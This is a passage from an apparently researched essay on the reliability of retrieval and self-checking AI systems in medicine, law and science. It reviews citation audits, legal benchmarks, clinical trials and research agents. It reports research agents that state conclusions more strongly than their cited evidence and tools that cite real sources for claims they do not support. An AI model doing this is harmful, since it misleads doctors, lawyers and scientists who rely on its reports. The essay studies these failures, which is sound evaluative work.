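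These models are old, but newer audits have found the same weakness. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave AI agents unsolved biomedical research questions and had judge models compare each claim with the title and abstract of the cited paper. Nearly all the cited papers existed, but GLM-5.1, the judge that produced these figures, found full support for the claim in 41% of DeepSeek-V4's citations and 30% of Qwen3.6's. It found full support in only 4% of its own 97 citations, so self-preference can't explain why it came last. Unsolved questions are harder to find sources for than a doctor's everyday ones, and a full paper may support a claim that its abstract doesn't mention.

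A system's measured reliability depends heavily on how its developer defines success. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), GPT-4.1 checked 200 claims about rare diseases against the abstracts that a retrieval system had cited for them. The abstracts contradicted only 1% of the claims, giving a "non-contradiction rate" of 99%, but they directly supported only 53%. For the other 46%, the abstract was on the right topic but did not make the claim. A self-evaluating system that rejects only contradicted claims, like the validator in RSIMed, would accept all of these unsupported claims.

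Developers can make part of the check exact by having models quote their sources word for word, since an ordinary program can look up each quotation in the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests how well models back their clinical claims with such quotations. A judge model must still decide whether the quotation supports the claim. None of these audits establishes that a source suits the patient, which *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) treats as a separate question.

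### Comparisons of the tools doctors use

Doctors mostly use finished products, which may search far better than a research prototype. In June 2026, Feng and colleagues compared OpenEvidence, an AI search tool, with three general-purpose models that could search the web: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. Specialists made 1,156 comparisons, each between answers from two of the four systems, chosen at random. OpenEvidence was in 742 of these comparisons.

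OpenEvidence won on all five qualities that the specialists rated. For accuracy, its win difference (the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost) was +24.7 points, compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5.

OpenEvidence had a commercial interest in this result. It supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the survey to 12,000 doctors, and paid those who took part. The researchers have no affiliation with the company. They fixed their analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the doctors contacted completed the survey, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. The tool still led in accuracy among doctors without accounts, but by less. Its lead also shrank, to 14.1 points, on questions from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built.

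The study's design limits what the ratings mean. In the main analysis, OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, which doctors rated without seeing the citations. The median comparison took about two minutes, long enough to form an impression of two answers but not to check many facts. The ratings also don't measure how often the preferred answer was dangerous. Since every system could search, the result shows the value of building a tool for doctors rather than the value of retrieval itself.

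Another study reached the opposite conclusion. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues released an early version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in June 2026. The final version compared OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini answered 97.4% of licensing exam questions correctly and OpenEvidence 89.6%, and that GPT scored 88.0% on realistic medical conversations and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

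The general-purpose models also did better on real questions from doctors. But Feng and colleagues point out that those questions came from a workplace version of ChatGPT and that 12 doctors from one institution graded the answers. Each study therefore took its real questions from users of one competing product, and that product's side won. This may be because doctors ask each tool the questions it handles well. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that one reviewer of the first submission saw "fundamental flaws" in its design, though the journal accepted a later version. A hospital choosing between these products would learn more from testing them on its own doctors' questions.

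### Effects on doctors and patients

Neither comparison measured what happened to patients. Simon Spichak, who reported on the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, notes that independent evaluations and data on patient outcomes are both lacking.

Some randomised trials have measured doctors' decisions, usually on written cases. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) summarise several in *AI Consilium*. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

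These trials are some of the best evidence for autonomy in medicine, because they suggest that adding a doctor doesn't always improve on the model. But in a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include. Doctors can also follow bad advice. In a 2023 experiment that Bokov and colleagues describe, biased AI recommendations made doctors' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem.

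The most extensive evidence from real patient visits comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and can diagnose and prescribe independently. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review an officer's notes and suggest changes. Its instructions include a summary of treatment guidelines, so it does not retrieve documents for each patient as a RAG system would. It resembles a judge model that evaluates the officer's work, and the officer decides whether to act on its suggestions.

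In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers had to click a button to get advice. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable drug. Agreement with an approved source therefore did not reliably indicate safety, even when doctors judged the agreement.

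By the measure used earlier for judge models, the officers caught about 42% of these errors. In the other 67 of the 115 cases, some or all of the harmful advice appeared in the final notes, though follow-up found no patient who was harmed as a result. Expert review protects patients only if the reviewers notice what is wrong, and these reviewers were busy and had less training than doctors. The tool also reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 visits.

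Penda then redesigned the tool to run in the background and show a green, yellow or red signal. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared officers with and without it across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. That is about one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18, and one fewer with a treatment error in every 14. The effects are large, but the tool also prompts officers to write fuller notes, and doctors may find fewer errors in fuller notes even if the care was the same. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI, which makes the model.

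In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 also rated the visits, and its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. A clinic that relied on GPT-4.1's ratings would have overestimated the benefit of its own tool.

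*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial whose main outcome was patients' health. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

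Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the interval ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a modest improvement. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less to improve.

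Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the officers' diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly in the AI group. This result may differ from the main outcome because better decisions have little effect on minor illnesses that mostly clear up by themselves, or because the effect was too small for the trial to detect. The researchers found no serious harm caused by the tool, but they caution that the trial could not rule out rare harms. By one estimate, detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

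A panel of doctors also examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated the advice in 42 of them as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers were free to ignore any alert, and they disregarded 23% entirely. The panel thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified, so the human check was far from perfect. But the trial's safety results reflect the tool and the officers together, and an autonomous system would have acted on all 42 pieces of bad advice.

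## Evidence from law

In 2023 and 2024, companies that sell legal research tools said retrieval had largely solved hallucination. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", and its rival LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. Neither company published evidence. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with more than 200 legal questions, which they registered in advance so that they could not pick questions to suit a result.

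### The first test of commercial tools

The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, to two Thomson Reuters tools (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and to GPT-4 for comparison. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted an answer as incomplete if it did not address the question or gave facts without citations.

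Westlaw's tool hallucinated on about 33% of questions, and the other two legal tools on about 17%. All three did better than GPT-4, which fits the claim that retrieval helps, but they fell far short of what the companies had advertised.

Part of the gap came from what the companies meant by hallucination. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a case that a different judge had decided. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that it linked to a real case, but the answer was false. Lexis+ AI also made the *Casey* mistake described earlier.

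The percentages also make a tool look better if it often gives incomplete answers. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately, so about 21% of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately, so about 44% of its complete answers contained one. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of questions, and over 40% of the rest contained a hallucination. A lawyer who received a complete answer from Ask Practical Law AI therefore had much less reason to trust it than the tool's 17% hallucination rate suggests.

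These figures are out of date. The researchers finished testing in April 2024, and LexisNexis then released a second version of its tool. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study did not cover newer products such as Westlaw's CoCounsel. The researchers also designed the questions to expose weaknesses, so the rates do not estimate how often the tools hallucinate on a lawyer's ordinary questions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives 17% to 33% as the rate at which legal retrieval systems hallucinate.

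Newer tools still make mistakes. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's office prepared with CoCounsel, although the brief cited real cases. One brief can't establish an error rate. Thomson Reuters said its own tests found fewer hallucinations than the study did, but LLRX quotes a complaint that the companies rely on internal data they have not made public.

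### Legal Research Bench

Drozdov and colleagues tested general-purpose models, rather than commercial legal products, on Legal Research Bench, a set of 413 questions covering eight areas of US law. Attorneys wrote the questions around new sets of facts so that a model could not simply recall the answer, and they gave a date for the answer where the law might change.

One of the published questions concerns a Virginia company that leased two refrigerated trailers from a finance firm. The compressors failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt and abandoned its warranty, and the company stopped paying the firm. The answer is that the firm is not responsible for the defects, because Virginia law treats the deal as a finance lease. The company has to keep paying and pursue the manufacturer.

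The attorneys set 12 criteria for this answer. Drozdov and colleagues use all-pass scoring, in which an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and all its cited authorities pass verification. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all genuine, but failed because it missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion but failed because it cited nothing. Five of the 13 models passed.

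The researchers tested models released between February and June 2026. The table shows six of them, including the three best and the weakest. Partial credit is the share of available points a model earned, and more important criteria are worth more points.

| Model | Fully correct, with tools | Partial credit, with tools | Fully correct, no tools | Turns per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
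| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 11.7 | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 58.5 | $7.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% | 25.2 | $2.46 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 83.2% | 6.3% | 47.0 | $1.37 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% | 99.6 | $1.74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 46.6 | $1.90 |

A model can earn high partial credit and still fail most questions, because a small chance of missing each criterion adds up to a large chance of missing at least one. If a model had a 91% chance of meeting each of nine criteria, and these chances were independent, it would meet all nine only 43% of the time.

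All-pass scoring is arguably too strict, since scores depended on how many criteria the attorneys set. On average, models passed 41.8% of questions with six or fewer criteria but only 15.2% of those with thirteen or more. The judge model was also slightly stricter than the attorneys, so the true pass rates may be a little higher.

But many of the failures were serious. Across all models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the criteria that the attorneys had weighted most heavily, such as the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% met every criterion but cited a source that was invalid or did not contain the authority claimed.

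### What retrieval adds

Without tools, the share of fully correct answers fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points, and by 34.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8. The weakest model with tools did better than the strongest without them. The models without tools had only one attempt, so the comparison measures the combined effect of losing the documents and the chance to work in rounds. Partial credit also fell, by an average of 25.6 points, so the models were missing much of the substance.

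In medicine, by contrast, retrieval did not help the strongest models that Kim and colleagues tested, which already answered most exam questions correctly from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 fully answered only 8.7% of the legal questions from memory, so there were few correct answers that retrieval could spoil. Scoring explains part of the contrast, since choosing an option in an exam is easier than writing an answer that meets nine criteria and cites valid sources.

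More searching did not predict better answers. Claude Opus 4.8 used the fewest turns of any model, while Kimi K2.6 used almost 100 and made about 86 web searches per question. The stronger models spent more of their effort reading and verifying authorities. Because this comparison is between different models, a given model might still improve if it searched for longer.

About 95% of runs finished within 50 minutes, although the limit was three hours. Each model therefore judged when its own research was complete, which is an informal kind of self-grading. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged its research complete, its answer still failed 57% of the time. However, the scoring gave no credit for declining to answer, so it created no incentive to withhold doubtful answers. A separate grader might also have caught some of the failures.

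The results are more encouraging on outdated law, where the models could search for later cases. They passed 28.7% of questions about whether a rule was still valid or how it had changed, close to their overall average of 27.2%. They passed 20.4% of questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states, compared with 29.9% of the others. Every model did worse on these questions.

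This pattern matters for self-grading because most of the graders described earlier check one passage or one claim at a time. Such a grader could confirm that an answer accurately describes each of two conflicting precedents but fail to detect that the answer follows the wrong one.

### Newer models

Models have improved since that test. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard that Drozdov and colleagues maintain, with a score of 55.8%. The leaderboard uses only 208 of the questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.8% on those, so the best score had risen by 12 points. Three other models were one question behind Gemini 4 Carbon.

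This progress leaves fewer errors for a self-evaluating system to catch. With the judge from the earlier example, which catches 84% of errors, about 12% of accepted answers would still be wrong, down from about 19%.

A newer model can be worse at legal research. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4%, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.1%. A law firm could therefore get worse research if its supplier changed the model without notice. Cost is also a poor guide to accuracy. Muse Spark 1.3 Max took about five minutes and $0.59 per question, while Gemini 4 Carbon took 52 minutes and $8.74 per question and got only one more question right.

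The best scores also vary widely by area, from 80% in health law to 45.5% in family law. The family law figure is based on only 22 questions, but family law was also the hardest area in the original test, with an average of 14.9%. People going through a divorce or custody dispute often have no lawyer, so unchecked answers might be most tempting in the area where the models did worst.

Models have similar difficulty when somebody gives them the documents. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, tests models on legal work such as reviewing a company's contracts before an acquisition. In November 2026, the leading model, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4% of the criteria but fully passed only 20.8% of the tasks.

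Hallucinations explain very few of the model's failures. It failed about 79 of every hundred tasks but made only about three material hallucinations per hundred. Most of the failures must therefore have come from unmet criteria. Checking each sentence against its source would not reveal an omitted contract clause.

Skill at one kind of legal work may not carry over to another. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* ranks models on a client-work test designed by the legal AI company Harvey. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 27.1%, while Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model at legal research, scored 17.5%.

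### Comparisons with lawyers

These scores would be easier to judge if lawyers had taken the same tests. Drozdov and colleagues don't report how attorneys would score on Legal Research Bench, and a busy associate might also miss one criterion in nine.

In another study, Vals AI, the company behind Legal Research Bench, compared three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with lawyers who researched by hand. According to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, the AI products matched or beat the lawyers on accuracy and scored within four points of each other. Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. 'The Big Players Didn't Play'* notes that some key companies did not take part, so the result may not hold for the tools most lawyers use.

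This is some of the best evidence in law for premise 4. If a tool makes no more mistakes than a lawyer, it seems unreasonable to reject it for making some. But the lawyers and the tools worked separately, so the study cannot show whether lawyers would catch a tool's mistakes or pass them on, as the clinical officers in Nairobi often did. A randomised trial could measure this by assigning lawyers to work with or without a retrieval tool and having other lawyers mark the work without knowing who had used the tool.

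### Citations in Chinese legal reports

US law is unusually well suited to retrieval because free databases hold many court opinions. LegalCiteTrust tests research reports on Chinese law, using 72 tasks that Li and colleagues built from existing legal research documents. Each task includes a list of subtopics to cover, so the test measures how well a system carries out a research plan, but not whether it can identify the legal issues by itself.

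Qwen's research agent, which searches in several steps, supplied the most legal evidence but had the least trustworthy citations. It scored 0.40 out of 1 for evidence and 0.72 for trustworthy citations, while GPT-5, which had no search tools, scored 0.19 and 0.86. A law firm that wanted many authorities to follow up might prefer Qwen's report, but a client with nobody to check the citations would be safer with GPT-5's.

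Retrieval may lower citation scores partly because it lets a model attempt harder citations. In the case-search experiment described earlier, the model cited 146 court cases when it could search for them, compared with only 4 in its original setting. Describing what a court decided and applying it to new facts is harder than citing a numbered article of a statute, so the lower score does not necessarily mean the model became worse at citing.

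Li and colleagues also tested whether checking could repair the reports. They compared a filter that removed citations to nonexistent sources with a revision based on feedback about whether each source existed, was described faithfully and supported the claim. The revision produced the clearer improvement. This supports premise 4, since it suggests that a system can use criticism of its citations to improve them. However, the final scores used the same three criteria as the feedback, so they may overstate the improvement a lawyer would notice.

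### Errors that reach the courts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated errors. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that the database listed 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), somebody had cited a real authority for something it does not support. A program that only checks whether a case exists would miss that kind of error.

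These numbers are not error rates. *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a matter only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and Charlotin states that the database does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings prepared with AI that contained no mistakes.

The count can also rise while the tools improve, if more people use them. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of AI-assisted filings doubled and the share with errors fell by a third, the number of filings with errors would still rise by a third. However, the database omits errors that nobody noticed, and a subtle misreading of a real case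 is easier to overlook than an invented case.

The database also does not mainly measure retrieval systems. Hicks notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. They may have used a free chatbot instead of a legal research tool, and the entries do not always identify the product.

Recent counts fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases overall.

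He may be right, but the latest figures could still grow. The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026, it listed 939 matters from before 2026, so Charlotin had added more than 200 older ones. If he adds as many cases late for 2026, some of the apparent decline could disappear.

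In a controlled test, Liu and colleagues had eight ChatGPT models draft legal documents and measured the share of citations that were invented or mismatched. That share fell from about 25% for early models to 1.2% for a model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1.

Measuring the rate in real filings is harder. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a search of millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 that found no spike in invalid case citations. One explanation Sobel, Liu and Park offer is that people also make citation errors. If lawyers have always mistyped volume and page numbers, a few thousand invented cases could be hard to see among the ordinary errors. A search for invalid citations would also miss a brief like the one in *Farris*, which attributed invented quotations to real cases.

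## Evidence from scientific research

In medicine and law, usually only an expert can tell whether an answer is right. In science, a program can sometimes check a proof, or an experiment can refute a hypothesis. Science is therefore a good place to test premise 4, the claim that checking its own work makes a system reliable enough for the field. The results depend heavily on the kind of check available.

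### Proofs

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models found the proof on 18 October, and that by the next day there was a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Each step of a Lean proof must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if one fails. The kernel is not a language model, so it doesn't have the learned errors of the model that wrote the proof, and persuasive wording has no effect on it. Unless it has a bug, the kernel rejects every invalid proof, even if a model submits thousands.

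Lean checks the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem the writer meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that some natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n, which most readers would call false. Likewise, a careless translation of a famous conjecture into Lean could result in a valid proof of a much easier statement.

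A mathematician still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. This is expert feedback, but it takes far less time than reading the proof, because the statement is usually much shorter.

### Experiments and data

Laboratory science has no equivalent of the kernel. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes an autonomous research system of the same name, built by Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research question, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching for papers and proposing hypotheses. It reads an average of 1,500 papers per run, then writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or the code behind an analysis.

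In one run, Kosmos analysed data from an experiment in which cooling had protected the brains of mice from injury. It concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which saves energy. The researchers who ran the experiment had reached the same conclusion in a paper that Kosmos did not have access to.

Kosmos also tried to rule out that the brains were making new nucleotides. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because the measurements showed how much of each substance was present but not how fast the brains were producing it. Settling the question would require another experiment with measurements over time, which more reading or self-grading could not replace.

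A check that needs fewer resources is to test a hypothesis against chance in existing data. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) did this for three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about radiation and cancer, comparing the genes Kosmos had picked with thousands of random genes or gene sets.

- Kosmos proposed that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. Across four cell lines, the relationship ran weakly in the opposite direction, and 76% of random sets of five genes showed one at least as strong.
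- It also proposed two genes that predict the response of breast cancer cells. One did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with the response, which only 0.39% of random genes matched.
- Its third proposal was a set of 12 genes for predicting whether prostate cancer returns. The set ranked patients better than about 98% of random sets, but the difference in risk between patients was not unusually large.

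Kosmos produced one well-supported finding, one false hypothesis and some weak or uncertain results. Nusrat and Nusrat note that its explanations are so fluent that all of its ideas can seem well founded.

An ordinary program can run this kind of test, and the result does not depend on a model's judgment. But a person had to choose a suitable comparison, and the test reused the data that had suggested the hypotheses. The test cannot show that CDO1 causes the response, or that the pattern would appear in patients.

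Mitchener and colleagues also had scientists judge 102 statements from three Kosmos reports, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis (47 of 55), 82.1% for those based on the literature (23 of 28), and 57.9% for those that interpreted the two together (11 of 19). With only 19 interpretations in the sample, their true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The order still makes sense, because a person can check an analysis by rerunning the code and a literature claim by looking up the paper, but neither settles whether an interpretation is right.

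### Answers drawn from the literature

When a scientist asks what is known about a topic, the only quick way to check the answer is to compare it with other texts. PaperQA2, an early self-evaluating retrieval system, searches for papers, summarises and scores the passages it finds, and can search again before it answers. It did well in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. Nine people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science answered some of the same questions, with about a week, full internet access and a cash reward for each right answer.

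When PaperQA2 gave an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the people. Out of every 100 questions, PaperQA2 got about 66 right and 12 wrong and declined the other 22. The people got about 68 right and 24 wrong. PaperQA2 was therefore more accurate because it was better at declining questions when it lacked the evidence, an ability that premise 4 requires. The team that built the system also ran the test, and multiple-choice questions about single facts are easier to grade than a literature review.

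*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches 45 million papers and drafts an answer. The system then writes up to three criticisms of the draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises. Finally, it checks that claims that need citations have them. Asai had also led the work on Self-RAG. *Nature* has since accepted *OpenScholar*, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), a statement by Ai2, which built the system with the University of Washington.

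Sixteen experts compared OpenScholar's answers to 108 questions with answers that other scientists had spent about an hour writing. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it used a much smaller model. When GPT-4o answered without retrieval, they preferred its answer to the scientists' 32% of the time.

OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, which might have impressed the experts. But in a further test with 50 questions, shortened answers still won or tied 75% of the time. A more serious limit is that the experts spent about five minutes on each question, which let them see that an answer covered more material but left little time to check its citations.

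Asai and colleagues also switched off parts of the system to measure what each contributed. The table gives the results for computer science questions. The correctness score depends mostly on whether an answer contains the points that experts listed, and the citation score combines precision and recall.

| Version | Correctness, GPT-4o | Citations, GPT-4o | Correctness, small model | Citations, small model |
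|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 57.7 | 39.5 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| Without self-criticism | 55.1 | 31.0 | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| Without sorting passages by relevance | 52.4 | 22.9 | 49.6 | 28.2 |

Self-criticism helped GPT-4o, but made almost no difference to the small model's correctness and slightly worsened its citations. Sorting the passages had a larger effect on both models. Much of OpenScholar's success therefore came from better retrieval rather than self-criticism.

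Later research agents, which search the web and write long reports, also had trouble improving their own work. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five of these agents to reflect on their reports and revise them. Among the four that cite sources, the share of cited claims that had support fell after revision. The drop was 2 to 10 percentage points for three of them, depending on the question set, and 56 to 67 points for Perplexity's agent. Only one of the five covered noticeably more of the required content after revising.

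Some of these agents use models that are now old, and a judge model did the grading. The instruction also didn't specify a fault, but a system that runs without an expert has nobody to point one out.

Newer agents still overstate their evidence. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. They took the main conclusions from each report, then had one model search the cited documents for supporting evidence and another search for evidence against. A judge model compared each conclusion with all the evidence found.

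One report concluded that a method of generating images looked more promising than an alternative. Human raters preferred that method in a paper the report cited, but a table in the same paper showed it scoring worse on an automated test. A judge given only the human ratings would have accepted the report's conclusion.

Depending on the questions, 23% to 32% of the conclusions from two versions of GPT-5.6 were materially stronger than the evidence, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These figures rely on a model's judgment, so they are better for comparing systems than for estimating exact error rates. One of the GPT-5.6 versions had opened only 19% of the pages it cited, a problem that would be easy to fix.

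Agents also miss papers. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven agents on finding the original studies of how calcium binds to a heart protein. Even the best agent missed about half of the papers on the experts' list. Checking only the papers it found would not have revealed the missing ones.

Experts also find it hard to check these reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. The specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of the claims with known answers, most of which contained a planted error. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which AI systems challenged the existing verdicts with evidence and the specialists decided whether each challenge was right. Experts may therefore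 be more useful for settling disputes raised by a model than for checking reports unaided.

### Invented references and retracted papers

The easiest check on a citation is whether its source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and agents cited. Some addresses did not work and had no archived copy, which suggests that they never existed. These made up about 10.7% of the addresses from research agents and 4.8% of those from models with ordinary web search.

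Rao and colleagues then gave three models a short program that tests links, and the share of broken links fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1%. Self-correction worked here because the program supplied a fact about the outside world and the model only had to act on it. A smaller model failed to do even that and kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

Many invented references now appear in published papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references are always hard to match, so they counted only the increase in unmatched references since language models came into wide use. By August 2025, this increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv (papers posted before peer review), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical articles) and 1.91% on SSRN (working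 papers in social science and law). They estimate that the four archives they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues also audited PubMed Central, but looked for individual fabricated references. They reported in a letter to *The Lancet* that the share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026 (described in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

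The two audits found the same trend but different rates. Zhao and colleagues' rate implies about 14 invented references per 100 biomedical papers in August 2025. Topaz's team found about 0.5 per 100 in the last quarter of that year, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. The lower figure is probably an undercount, because the audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers, as Practical Neurology notes, and an invented paper will often lack one. The higher figure could include real sources that have become harder to match for other reasons.

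Citation audits can be badly wrong. One audit reported in January 2026 that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) found that the audit's program had misread text from PDF files, and that only 13 of 9,012 references, or 0.14%, were invented.

Nine of those 13 combined the subject of a real paper with invented authors and a changed title or venue. Two carried the real paper's correct arXiv number, so a program that only looked up the number would have accepted them. A comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the other seven by reading the entries.

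*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, with half of these papers coming from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a large computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

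Screening catches only some invented references. ArXiv's moderators reject papers that contain them more often than other papers, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references still get through. When they traced biology preprints to their journal versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there. ArXiv has introduced initial penalties for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Topaz's team wants journals to check references automatically when authors submit a paper, and to screen published papers too. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the team flagged remain uncorrected.

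Retracted papers are harder for a model to recognise than invented ones, because they exist. The offline models that Thelwall tested missed most retractions and wrongly called only 55 of 34,070 other articles retracted, so they were treating almost every paper as sound. The test measured what models remember, so it doesn't show how often systems with search rely on retracted work.

### How an error becomes a source

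An invented reference can come to look real. If a scientist publishes an article that cites a paper a model made up, Google Scholar may create an entry for that paper, because it builds some of its entries from reference lists. The next person or program to check the reference can then find the entry and accept it. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have increased steeply since 2024. Their audit accepted a title if Google Scholar listed several papers citing it, so an invented paper could pass once enough articles had copied the reference. According to HealthDay, Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the fabrications his team found.

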